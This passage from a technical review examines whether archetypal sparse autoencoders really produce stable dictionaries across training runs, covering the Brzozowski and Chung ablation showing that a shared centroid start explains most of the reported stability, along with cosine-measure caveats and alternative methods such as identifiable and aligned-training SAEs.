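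The second test fitted archetypal analysis separately to each image's 261 tokens, and about ten archetypes were enough to match the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE, however, had to use the same dictionary for every image. PCA with nine directions would fit each image's tokens at least as well as ten archetypes, so the good fit mostly confirms that those tokens occupy few dimensions. The test also used only one convex hull per image, so it doesn't show whether several hulls add together.

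The third test addresses the hypothesis more directly. After clustering, the archetypes formed blocks whose members tend to be active together, as they might if they belonged to separate groups. A comparison with shuffled data would show how much of this pattern comes from the clustering itself.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, 2026) also argues for treating geometric objects, alongside individual directions, as basic units of interpretability. This idea doesn't depend on Minkowski sums. The structure of these objects is rarely visible in single atoms, so the paper recommends searching for coherent groups of atoms.

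### Finding gaps in image generators

Earlier, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) used an archetypal SAE to find things that image generators draw too rarely or too often. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained 32,000 atoms on DINOv2, with five active codes per token, in about 24 GPU-hours. They call the model an RA-SAE, but their formula is the strict $D = WA$.

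They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a large web dataset, and had four generators produce new images from the captions. They then compared each atom's average activation on the real and generated images, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference. Atoms below 0.1 counted as suppressed and those above 0.9 as exaggerated.

All four generators left out the plain white areas of documents and exaggerated the shadows under animals. Only Kandinsky's images lacked pans. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar gaps (a correlation of 0.82 across atoms), while version 1.5's gaps correlated less with those of PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). Discrepancies tended to be larger for rare concepts than for common ones.

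Bohacek and colleagues chose an archetypal SAE to make the results independent of the random seed, but their main analysis doesn't include a repeat with a second dictionary or a comparison with an ordinary SAE. The same dictionary encodes both sets of images, so seed effects shouldn't favor either set, but they could still change which gaps the method finds. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms fire less often than stable ones, so findings about rare concepts may be the least likely to recur with a different seed.

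### The Overcomplete library and outside tests

Other researchers can try the method with Overcomplete, the Kempner Institute's Python library, which is available on PyPI. It is mainly for vision, and its documentation refers people who work on language models to other tools, including SAE Lens and EleutherAI's Sparsify. The archetypal example in the documentation uses random numbers as anchor points. Users have to replace these with centroids or sampled activations, since otherwise the hull is unrelated to their data.

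Few independent tests of archetypal SAEs exist, and both applications to DINOv2 share authors with the original paper. Choi and colleagues point out that studies of SAE consistency use different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures, which makes the reported gains hard to compare. Their matched comparison covers six SAE designs, none of them archetypal.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) doesn't test the hull constraint either, but its ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2 had a matched cosine of 0.836 across seeds, compared with 0.542 in the original archetypal experiments. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 paper used 4,096 atoms with 40 active per token, ignored the sign of the cosines, and started the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder. It also found that stability depends heavily on the training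 recipe, so the archetypal SAE's advantage might be much smaller against a better-trained baseline.

Second, they prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For example, if the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 1) can be written as 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) or as (1, 0) + (1, 1). Two encoders could therefore share this dictionary and reconstruct the activation perfectly, yet activate different atoms. In their TopK runs on DINOv2, the overlap between the active sets (shared atoms divided by atoms active in either run) was 0.519, so about 27 of the 40 atoms active in each run matched.

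This matters for the DINOv2 findings because claims about where "elsewhere" or register atoms fire depend on the codes. An archetypal dictionary may make the codes less stable. Nelson and colleagues' guarantee requires atoms that are active together to be nearly perpendicular, but RA-SAE atoms on DINOv2 shared a strong common direction and included near-duplicates. Measuring the overlap of active atoms between archetypal runs would show whether this is a problem in practice.

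Brzozowski and Chung ran the main outside test of archetypal SAEs, training them on both vision and language activations. Zhang and colleagues also briefly reported a collapse on Pythia.

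## June 2026: the ablation that traced stability to a shared starting point

Two archetypal SAEs can end up with similar dictionaries because training converges on similar solutions or because both runs started from the same dictionary. In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung argued that the shared starting point explains most of the similarity. When they removed the hull constraint but kept the starting dictionary, the final dictionaries were even more similar across runs.

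### Identical decoders at step zero

Their argument depends on the identity initialization in the published code, which makes any two runs with the same anchor points $C$ start training with identical decoders.

Ordinary SAEs start from different random decoders. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, an atom's nearest neighbor in another random dictionary has a cosine similarity of about 0.13, so two ordinary runs start about 0.87 apart in cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). They can reach a high stability score only if their decoders become more similar during training, whereas archetypal runs can also do so by staying near their shared starting point.

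Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement between two dictionaries at the end of training, from stabilization, which means that runs with different starting dictionaries become more alike as they train. Two runs with the same starting dictionary and a learning rate of zero would have perfect stability but no stabilization. Brzozowski and Chung consider stabilization better evidence that atoms reflect the network, because it occurs only if training on the data moves different dictionaries toward the same result.

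The archetypal runs differed in their encoder weights and batch order, but the stability score is computed only from the decoder, which the encoder's randomness affects only through the gradients. By contrast, Paulo and Belrose varied all the starting weights but not the batch order. In the conference version of their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call for consistency across runs to become a standard measure. Scores from different papers would be comparable only if researchers also agreed on what should vary between runs.

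The argument also assumes that the published runs shared $C$, which the 2025 paper doesn't confirm. Brzozowski and Chung infer it from the code, where k-means gives the same centroids when run on the same data with the same seed. If each run had clustered the data with a new seed, the starting dictionaries would have differed, and the explanation would apply less directly to the published scores.

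### Distance during training

To test for stabilization, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of TopK SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia 160M and compared their dictionaries every 100 steps. Each SAE had 4,096 atoms and 20 active codes per token, and trained on 50 million tokens, or about 24,400 steps. For the archetypal SAEs, they set $\delta$ to 1 and clustered 500,000 centered activations into 4,096 centroids, one for each atom. (The default in the 2025 experiments was about eight centroids per atom.)

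They measured the distance between two runs as one minus the nearest-neighbor score.

| SAE | How the two decoders started | Distance at the start | Distance after 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Different random atoms | About 0.87 (calculated) | 0.17 |
| Archetypal TopK | Different random weights and shifts | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Archetypal TopK | The same centroids | 0 | 0 |

The archetypal SAEs with random starts stabilized, but less than the ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung say they converged at roughly half the rate. The distance fell by a factor of 2.5 for the archetypal runs and about 5 for the ordinary ones, which fits their description if the distance shrinks by a constant proportion. In absolute terms, the archetypal runs closed about three quarters as much distance as the ordinary runs did.

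The random start may have put the archetypal SAEs at a disadvantage. The distance of 0.88 matches that of unrelated random directions. If each atom had started on a randomly chosen centroid, about 63% of one run's atoms would have had an exact copy in the other run, and the distance would have been below 0.37. More likely, each atom's weights were spread over many centroids. On centered data such mixtures nearly cancel out, so the random shifts set the atoms' directions, and adjusting the mixing weights can't easily change them. The identity initialization avoids this problem.

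A fairer test would use more centroids than atoms and start each run from its own random selection of centroids. With 32,000 centroids, two selections of 4,096 would have about an eighth of their atoms in common. The runs would start from different dictionaries, but every atom would still start on a centroid, as the method intends.

### Removing the hull constraint

The ablation used the example notebook Fel and colleagues published, which trains on DINOv2 patches from images of rabbits. Brzozowski and Chung repeated it on layer 6 of Pythia 160M, using text from Wikipedia. They trained for 20 epochs and centered the activations in both settings. They also fixed the random seed before each run so differences in encoder weights wouldn't affect the comparison between conditions.

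The distance in the table is one minus the stability score, so lower values mean better agreement.

| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal with the projection off | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

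The last two rows are identical because they describe the same model. Turning off the projection freezes $W$, removes the limit on the shifts $\Lambda$, and starts $\Lambda$ at the centroids, so $\Lambda$ becomes an ordinary decoder that can move freely. With matching seeds, both versions perform the same calculation, so their agreement is a useful check on the code but not a second piece of evidence.

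Removing the hull constraint reduced the distance between runs from 0.243 to 0.068 on DINOv2 and from 0.170 to 0.112 on Pythia. If the constraint were responsible for the agreement between runs, the distance should have risen. Reconstruction also improved, especially on Pythia, where the unexplained variance fell from 24% to 9%. Compared with random starts, centroid starts lowered R² by only 0.003 on DINOv2 and 0.023 on Pythia.

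The DINOv2 results only partly reproduce the original ones. Converted to stability scores, the distances are 0.567 for TopK with random starts, 0.757 for the archetypal SAE and 0.932 for TopK started from centroids. Fel and colleagues reported 0.542 for TopK and 0.927 for the RA-SAE. The score for TopK with random starts is close to theirs, but the archetypal score is much lower. Only TopK started from centroids, which has no archetypal constraint, matches the published RA-SAE score. The settings differ in data, training length and preprocessing, so it's unclear why the archetypal SAE did worse here.

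On Pythia, the archetypal SAE hardly improved stability even with its shared start. It scored 0.830, compared with 0.800 for ordinary SAEs that started from unrelated dictionaries.

Brzozowski and Chung suggest that centroids help because they lie in dense regions of the data. The atoms then have less far to travel, so the batch order has less influence on where they end up. However, the comparison changes two things at once, since the starting atoms are both centroids and the same in each run. Two more controls would separate these effects:

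- **A shared random start.** If this gave nearly the same stability, the quality of the centroids would matter little.
- **Separate centroid starts.** Each run would cluster the data with its own seed. Good agreement would then be real stabilization, and a point in favor of starting from centroids.

The first control may well show high agreement. The DeepMind SAEs whose dictionaries matched across neighboring layers also started from a shared random seed.

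### Do the two experiments fit together?

Each experiment covers three of the four combinations of start and constraint, and they leave out different ones.

| | Different random starts | Same start from centroids |
|---|---|---|
| No hull constraint | Ablation: 0.433 (DINOv2), 0.200 (Pythia). Trajectory: 0.17 | Ablation: 0.068 (DINOv2), 0.112 (Pythia). Trajectory: not tested |
| Hull constraint | Ablation: not tested. Trajectory: 0.35 | Ablation: 0.243 (DINOv2), 0.170 (Pythia). Trajectory: 0 |

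In all three direct comparisons between constrained and free atoms with the same kind of start, the constrained runs ended farther apart than the free ones. This is consistent evidence against a stabilizing effect of the constraint, although the random-start comparison has the weakness described above.

The results for archetypal SAEs with a shared start are harder to explain. On Pythia, their distance stayed at 0 in the trajectory experiment but reached 0.170 in the ablation. The experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures. The choice of measure probably isn't the main reason for the discrepancy, because nearest-neighbor and matched distances are usually close. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two matching rules identified almost the same features in ordinary SAEs, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

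Brzozowski and Chung attribute the flat line to the limit on the shifts, which they say keeps the two runs within $2\delta$ of each other. That would hold if the mixing weights stayed fixed, but they are also trained and can move an atom anywhere in the hull. The limit is also on Euclidean distance, while the graph shows cosine distance. With $\delta = 1$, the bound is 2, the largest possible cosine distance, so any result would satisfy it.

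The mixing weights probably changed in the ablation, because shifts alone could produce a distance of 0.170 only for mixtures shorter than about $3.4\delta$.

The mixing weights could also have changed a lot in the trajectory experiment. Brzozowski and Chung trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient, so even weights with small gradients can change substantially. Each atom had one weight that started at 1 and 4,095 that started at 0. Over 24,400 steps of up to about 0.0003 each, the weights that started at 0 could easily have overtaken the one that started at 1.

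The line may be flat because the two runs shared more than their decoders. Brzozowski and Chung say they follow the convention of varying the starting weights but not the batch order. If the encoders also started out the same, both runs would have performed identical calculations, and the distance would have stayed at 0 with any method. Alternatively, the mixing weights may have received no gradient, as in the short version of the code in the 2025 paper. Reporting how far $W$ moved from the identity matrix would help settle this.

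This doesn't undermine the main argument, which depends only on the identical start and the ablation. But the flat line isn't good evidence that archetypal SAEs preserve their starting dictionary throughout training.

### Cosine similarity on uncentered data

Brzozowski and Chung also criticize the stability score itself. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so vectors that are all far from the origin in the same direction have high cosine similarity even if they are far from each other. They compare this to the stars of a distant galaxy, which appear close together from Earth.

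For example, the centroids (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1.

Real centroids show a milder version of this effect, with average cosines of 0.298 on DINOv2 and 0.362 on Pythia that disappear after centering. A method that keeps its atoms near the uncentered centroids will therefore get some agreement from the mean alone. Random atoms don't have this advantage at the start of training.

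Brzozowski and Chung say this makes centroids look 0.30 to 0.36 closer than they are. That is the average for arbitrary pairs, but the effect on closely matched pairs is smaller. If the mean makes up 29.8% of each atom's squared length, unrelated atoms score 0.30 instead of 0, but atoms that would otherwise score 0.9 score 0.93. Like the correction for chance agreement, correcting for the mean would lower the published stability of 0.927 only to about 0.90, so the distortion can't account for most of the gap between archetypal and ordinary SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung also say their main conclusion doesn't depend on the distortion.

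Whether the distortion affected the published scores depends on the preprocessing. The 2025 paper reports standardizing the activations, which would have removed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code, either before k-means or during training. They conclude that the reported stability scores were computed without it. This is well supported for the notebook, a small example that uses one class of images, but the large ImageNet runs may have used a separate standardization step that isn't public. Only the original training scripts or the saved centroids could show whether they did.

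Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Brzozowski and Chung object to this, at least in language models, because it treats the coordinates as meaningful when the choice of axes in the activations they study is arbitrary. Rescaling changes the clusters that k-means finds, the cosines between atoms, and how much freedom a given $\delta$ allows. For a fixed set of anchor points, it doesn't change which mixtures are available, because it stretches the data and the hull together. They therefore subtract the mean without rescaling.

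### How far the results generalize

The experiments are small. The vision results use a single class of images, the language results use one layer of one model, and each distance compares two runs, whereas Fel and colleagues compared four runs on each of four vision models. With only one pair of runs per condition, the experiments don't estimate how much the distances would vary, which matters most for small differences such as 0.170 versus 0.200 on Pythia.

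Brzozowski and Chung took their settings from the reference code and didn't search for better ones. They acknowledge that the constraint might help with other settings and that longer training might change the order of the results. All the DINOv2 SAEs in the ablation explained less than 58% of the variance, compared with 89% for the RA-SAE in the original experiments. A hull built from all of ImageNet could also behave differently from one built from pictures of rabbits.

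Still, the ablation shows that a shared start can produce the reported level of stability without any hull constraint. To defend the constraint's role, an experiment would need to show that archetypal SAEs converge better than ordinary SAEs when they start from different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published such a test or replied to the criticism, and no one seems to have independently replicated the ablation yet.

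### Comparing agreement with chance

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, from the same period, calculates the nearest-neighbor score expected by chance between two random dictionaries and reports the scores of trained dictionaries as multiples of it. The formula is derived from the expected maximum of many random cosines, and its results matched the scores of simulated dictionaries to within 0.03%.

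In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and leveled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. On one layer of Pythia 410M, dictionaries of different sizes all reached agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance after enough training. Stopping when reconstruction no longer improves can therefore make SAEs seem less reproducible than they would be with more training. The same could be true of the archetypal SAEs that ended 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens.

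Liu also found that restarting dead atoms raised agreement only temporarily. The score reached 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have led to the wrong conclusion, which supports Brzozowski and Chung's case for tracking the distance throughout training.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar delay. With limited training, reconstruction looked finished while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of chance. The paper recommends reporting how well the codes agree on new data, along with tests on known features or practical tasks.

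Neither abstract mentions archetypal SAEs, and a random baseline wouldn't have revealed that these SAEs share a starting point, because it treats untrained dictionaries as unrelated. The appropriate baseline is the similarity between the two dictionaries each method starts from. If the frozen random decoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested shared a starting point, a perfect stability score would be no higher than this baseline.

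### Making the codes identifiable

Nelson and colleagues took a different approach, looking for conditions under which both the atoms and the codes should recur. They changed the TopK SAE in three steps:

1. They let codes be negative and kept the $k$ codes with the largest absolute values. The SAE then doesn't need separate atoms for opposite directions.
2. They added a penalty on similarity between atoms that are likely to be active together.
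3. They replaced the single-pass encoder with one that refines its codes over five steps.

For a set $S$ of atoms with length one, the penalty is equivalent to reducing

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j \in S} \cos^2(D_i, D_j).$$

The overlap is zero when all the atoms in the set are at right angles. Similar atoms raise it, and an encoder can more easily exchange one for another without changing the reconstruction much. Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs must have nearly the same atoms and codes if the overlap is low enough, reconstruction is good enough, and the data contain varied enough combinations of atoms.

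The table gives their results on DINOv2, with each row adding one change.

| SAE | Matched cosine | Overlap of active atoms | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.217 |
| With negative codes | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.235 |
| With the similarity penalty | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.237 |
| With the five-step encoder | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.191 |

No version was best on every measure. The penalty made the active atoms more consistent but slightly reduced agreement between dictionaries. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but the least agreement. But on synthetic data with independent random features, the same encoder recovered almost identical dictionaries and codes in every run. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem on real activations is mainly optimization.

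The June 2026 paper cites the archetypal SAE but doesn't include it in the experiments. The RA-SAE's atoms share a common direction, which suggests it might score badly on the formula above. The 2025 results imply an average cosine of about 0.17 between pairs of atoms. At that average, a set of 80 atoms would score at least 2.2, compared with 0.163 for the ordinary TopK SAE on DINOv2 and about 0.10 for random directions. This is only a rough estimate, because atoms that fire together may be less alike than typical pairs.

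### Aligning the encoder with the decoder

A few weeks before publishing the ablation, Brzozowski and Chung had proposed their own way to make SAEs more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires each atom's encoder vector $e$ and decoder vector $d$ to have an inner product of one. The reason is easiest to see in an SAE with one atom and no biases. If it reconstructs a data point $x$ perfectly, then $x = (e \cdot x)\,d$, so $x$ is a multiple of $d$. Substituting that multiple for $x$ gives $e \cdot d = 1$.

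Training adjusts an unrestricted vector $a$ and calculates the encoder from it:

$$e = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d.$$

For $a = (1, 3)$ and $d = (2, 0)$, the inner product is 2, so the formula subtracts a quarter of $d$ from $a$ and gives $e = (0.5, 3)$, whose inner product with $d$ is 1. The rule adds no settings to tune, and on Pythia it restricts only one of the encoder vector's 768 degrees of freedom.

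Brzozowski and Chung found that many atoms in existing SAEs already had inner products near one, while another group had values near zero. Atoms with values near one were more likely to have a close counterpart in a second SAE (correlation 0.65) and were somewhat easier to describe automatically (correlation 0.32).

On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned training improved reconstruction and left almost no dead atoms, compared with around 20% in ordinary ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 atoms. On Gemma, with about 65,000 atoms and 20 active codes per token, aligned TopK SAEs also agreed better across seeds throughout training. The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't give the final distances. Some of the improvement may come from having fewer dead atoms.

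Aligned training and the hull constraint haven't been compared directly. *Aligned Training* mentions archetypal SAEs only to cite the ablation, which includes no aligned SAE. A fair comparison would train both on the same activations from different starting dictionaries.

### Solving for the codes directly

Choi and colleagues went further by optimizing the codes for each input without a trained encoder. Since the seed affects the atoms through the codes, better codes should make runs more alike. Across 36 combinations of model, dictionary size and sparsity, their method had an average matched cosine of 0.84. That was about 18% above the average of six non-archetypal SAE designs, but only 1.9% above the best of them. The codes improved more, with a correlation between runs 13% above that of the best competing design.

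For the largest Pythia dictionaries, training took about ten times as long per token as it did for a TopK SAE, and calculating the codes afterward took about 22 times as long.
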